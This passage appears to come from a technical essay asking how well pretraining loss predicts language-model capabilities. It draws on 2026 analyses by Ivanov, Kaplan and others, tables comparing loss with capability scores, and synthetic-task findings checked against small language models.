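The small effect of architecture can be consistent with the formal-language experiments by Mészáros and colleagues, in which architectures with almost equal losses scored between 54% and 98% on impossible bracket prompts. A loss-to-loss law compares averages over whole data sets, while the bracket prompts isolate one kind of input absent from training. An architecture could do badly on a rare construction and still lie on the same curve as the others, because the construction hardly affects either average.

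Differences in training data also make it hard to compare generations of models by their loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed data set. At their largest training budget, better data improved computing efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

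OpenAI's curve has the same weakness. If newer models train on more code, their loss on code will fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov checked for this in open-weight models by measuring loss on three mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous data, with three data sets in each. Losses on the mixtures correlated strongly with one another, but losses on individual data sets sometimes correlated less strongly.

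### From loss to benchmark scores

Ivanov also tested how well loss predicts ability in 19 open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model as it was after pretraining). A linear formula explained 90% of the variance in scores.

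At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so lower loss does not account for about half of that progress. If two models had the same loss but were released 18 months apart, the newer one would score about ten points higher.

The 90% figure applies to loss and release date together, so it doesn't show how well loss alone would rank the models. Nineteen models are also a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the trend holds for the leading closed models.

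Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December with data from his own company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argues that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind this argument, including scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

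| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 score in the order their losses predict, but o3, a reasoning model, scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart.

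Loss also does not measure what a model gains from written step-by-step reasoning. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI found that such reasoning does not lower a model's log-perplexity.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper one. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that appear in real text. A softmax output never quite reaches zero, but the increase in loss could still be large. If one token in 500 contains a Z and the loss on each of those tokens is 20 nats higher, the average loss rises by 0.04 nats, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

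The lower limit is a tendency observed in scores averaged over many benchmarks, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of ability on every kind of input.

### Equal loss before the same later training

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 shows that a base model's loss does not determine the finished model's abilities. But o3 went through much more reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that pretraining itself left those abilities undetermined. The published losses describe the models before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, a model no longer simply predicts its pretraining text, so even a perfect fit to that text would be less informative about its behaviour.

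A cleaner test is to give models with equal loss the same later training. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, the source of the saturation argument and the 10% difference in accuracy mentioned earlier, did this with simplified data sets for which the lowest possible loss was known. It found three ways to produce models with the same minimal loss but different results on later tasks: continuing to train after the loss had converged, using a larger model, and changing the training algorithm. Among models with equal loss, those in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, tended to do better on the later tasks.

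These results are still synthetic, and the 2026 figures can't serve as a replication because successive commercial models differ in their later training and often in their data and size too. Researchers could replicate the results in large models without knowing the entropy of text, but they would need several base models with the same loss on the same data, all fine-tuned identically.

### Ranking models and predicting a single answer

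Loss can rank models correctly on average and still predict very little about behaviour on a particular unusual input. GPT-4.5's loss is about 0.027 nats per token lower than GPT-4o's. Suppose GPT-4.5 had an extra loss of 10 nats on some construction that accounts for one token in 10,000. This would raise its average loss by only 0.001 nats, so it could get the construction wrong every time and keep nearly all of its lead. The same failure can barely affect a capability index if few of the index's questions involve the construction.

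In a copying test by Veličković and colleagues, the language model Gemma 3 4B became much less likely to copy long strings correctly, but its average loss did not reveal this.

Even general abilities are hard to predict from loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Researchers can plot abilities against loss once the models exist, but they can't predict from the plot what the next model will do with a prompt unlike any they have tried.

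### Which small-model results have counterparts in language models?

Researchers have tried some of the synthetic findings on language models, though mostly on small ones.

| Finding from synthetic tasks | Closest evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| A low average loss can hide a wrong copy of a long string | Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, showed the same pattern |
| Allowing more reasoning steps in training can keep helping on unfamiliar problems after it stops helping on familiar ones | Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed this on arithmetic, though short limits may have suppressed an existing ability |
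| Keeping attention from spreading out is not enough for long inputs | A 162-million-parameter model with such a mechanism still found a hidden number in only 15 of 100 trials |
| Models with the same perfect score can follow different rules | 79 models with about 19 million parameters split between two rules, after training only on simple English sentences |
| The weighting of training tokens affects whether induction heads form | A model with 3 million parameters showed this on ordinary text |
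| After the source changes, models keep the Bayes predictor's wrong assumptions | None; Feder and Urbanke expect it but did not test it |
| With enough training tasks, more data moves a model towards a general solution that is not the training optimum | None; Raventós and colleagues studied only synthetic regression |

The largest model in the table has 4 billion parameters, while Ivanov's sample goes up to 1 trillion, so none of these findings is supported by evidence from models near the frontier. The evidence on flip-flop errors is similarly limited. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that these errors cause some hallucinations in large language models, but their controlled experiments used synthetic strings.

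The first five findings were easier to carry over to language models because researchers only need to know the right answer, such as the string to copy, or look for a particular attention head. The last two compare a model with the Bayes predictor for its training data, which nobody can compute for natural text. To test them in a language model, researchers could mix documents from a known synthetic source into its training text, then compare its forecasts on those documents with the exact ones.
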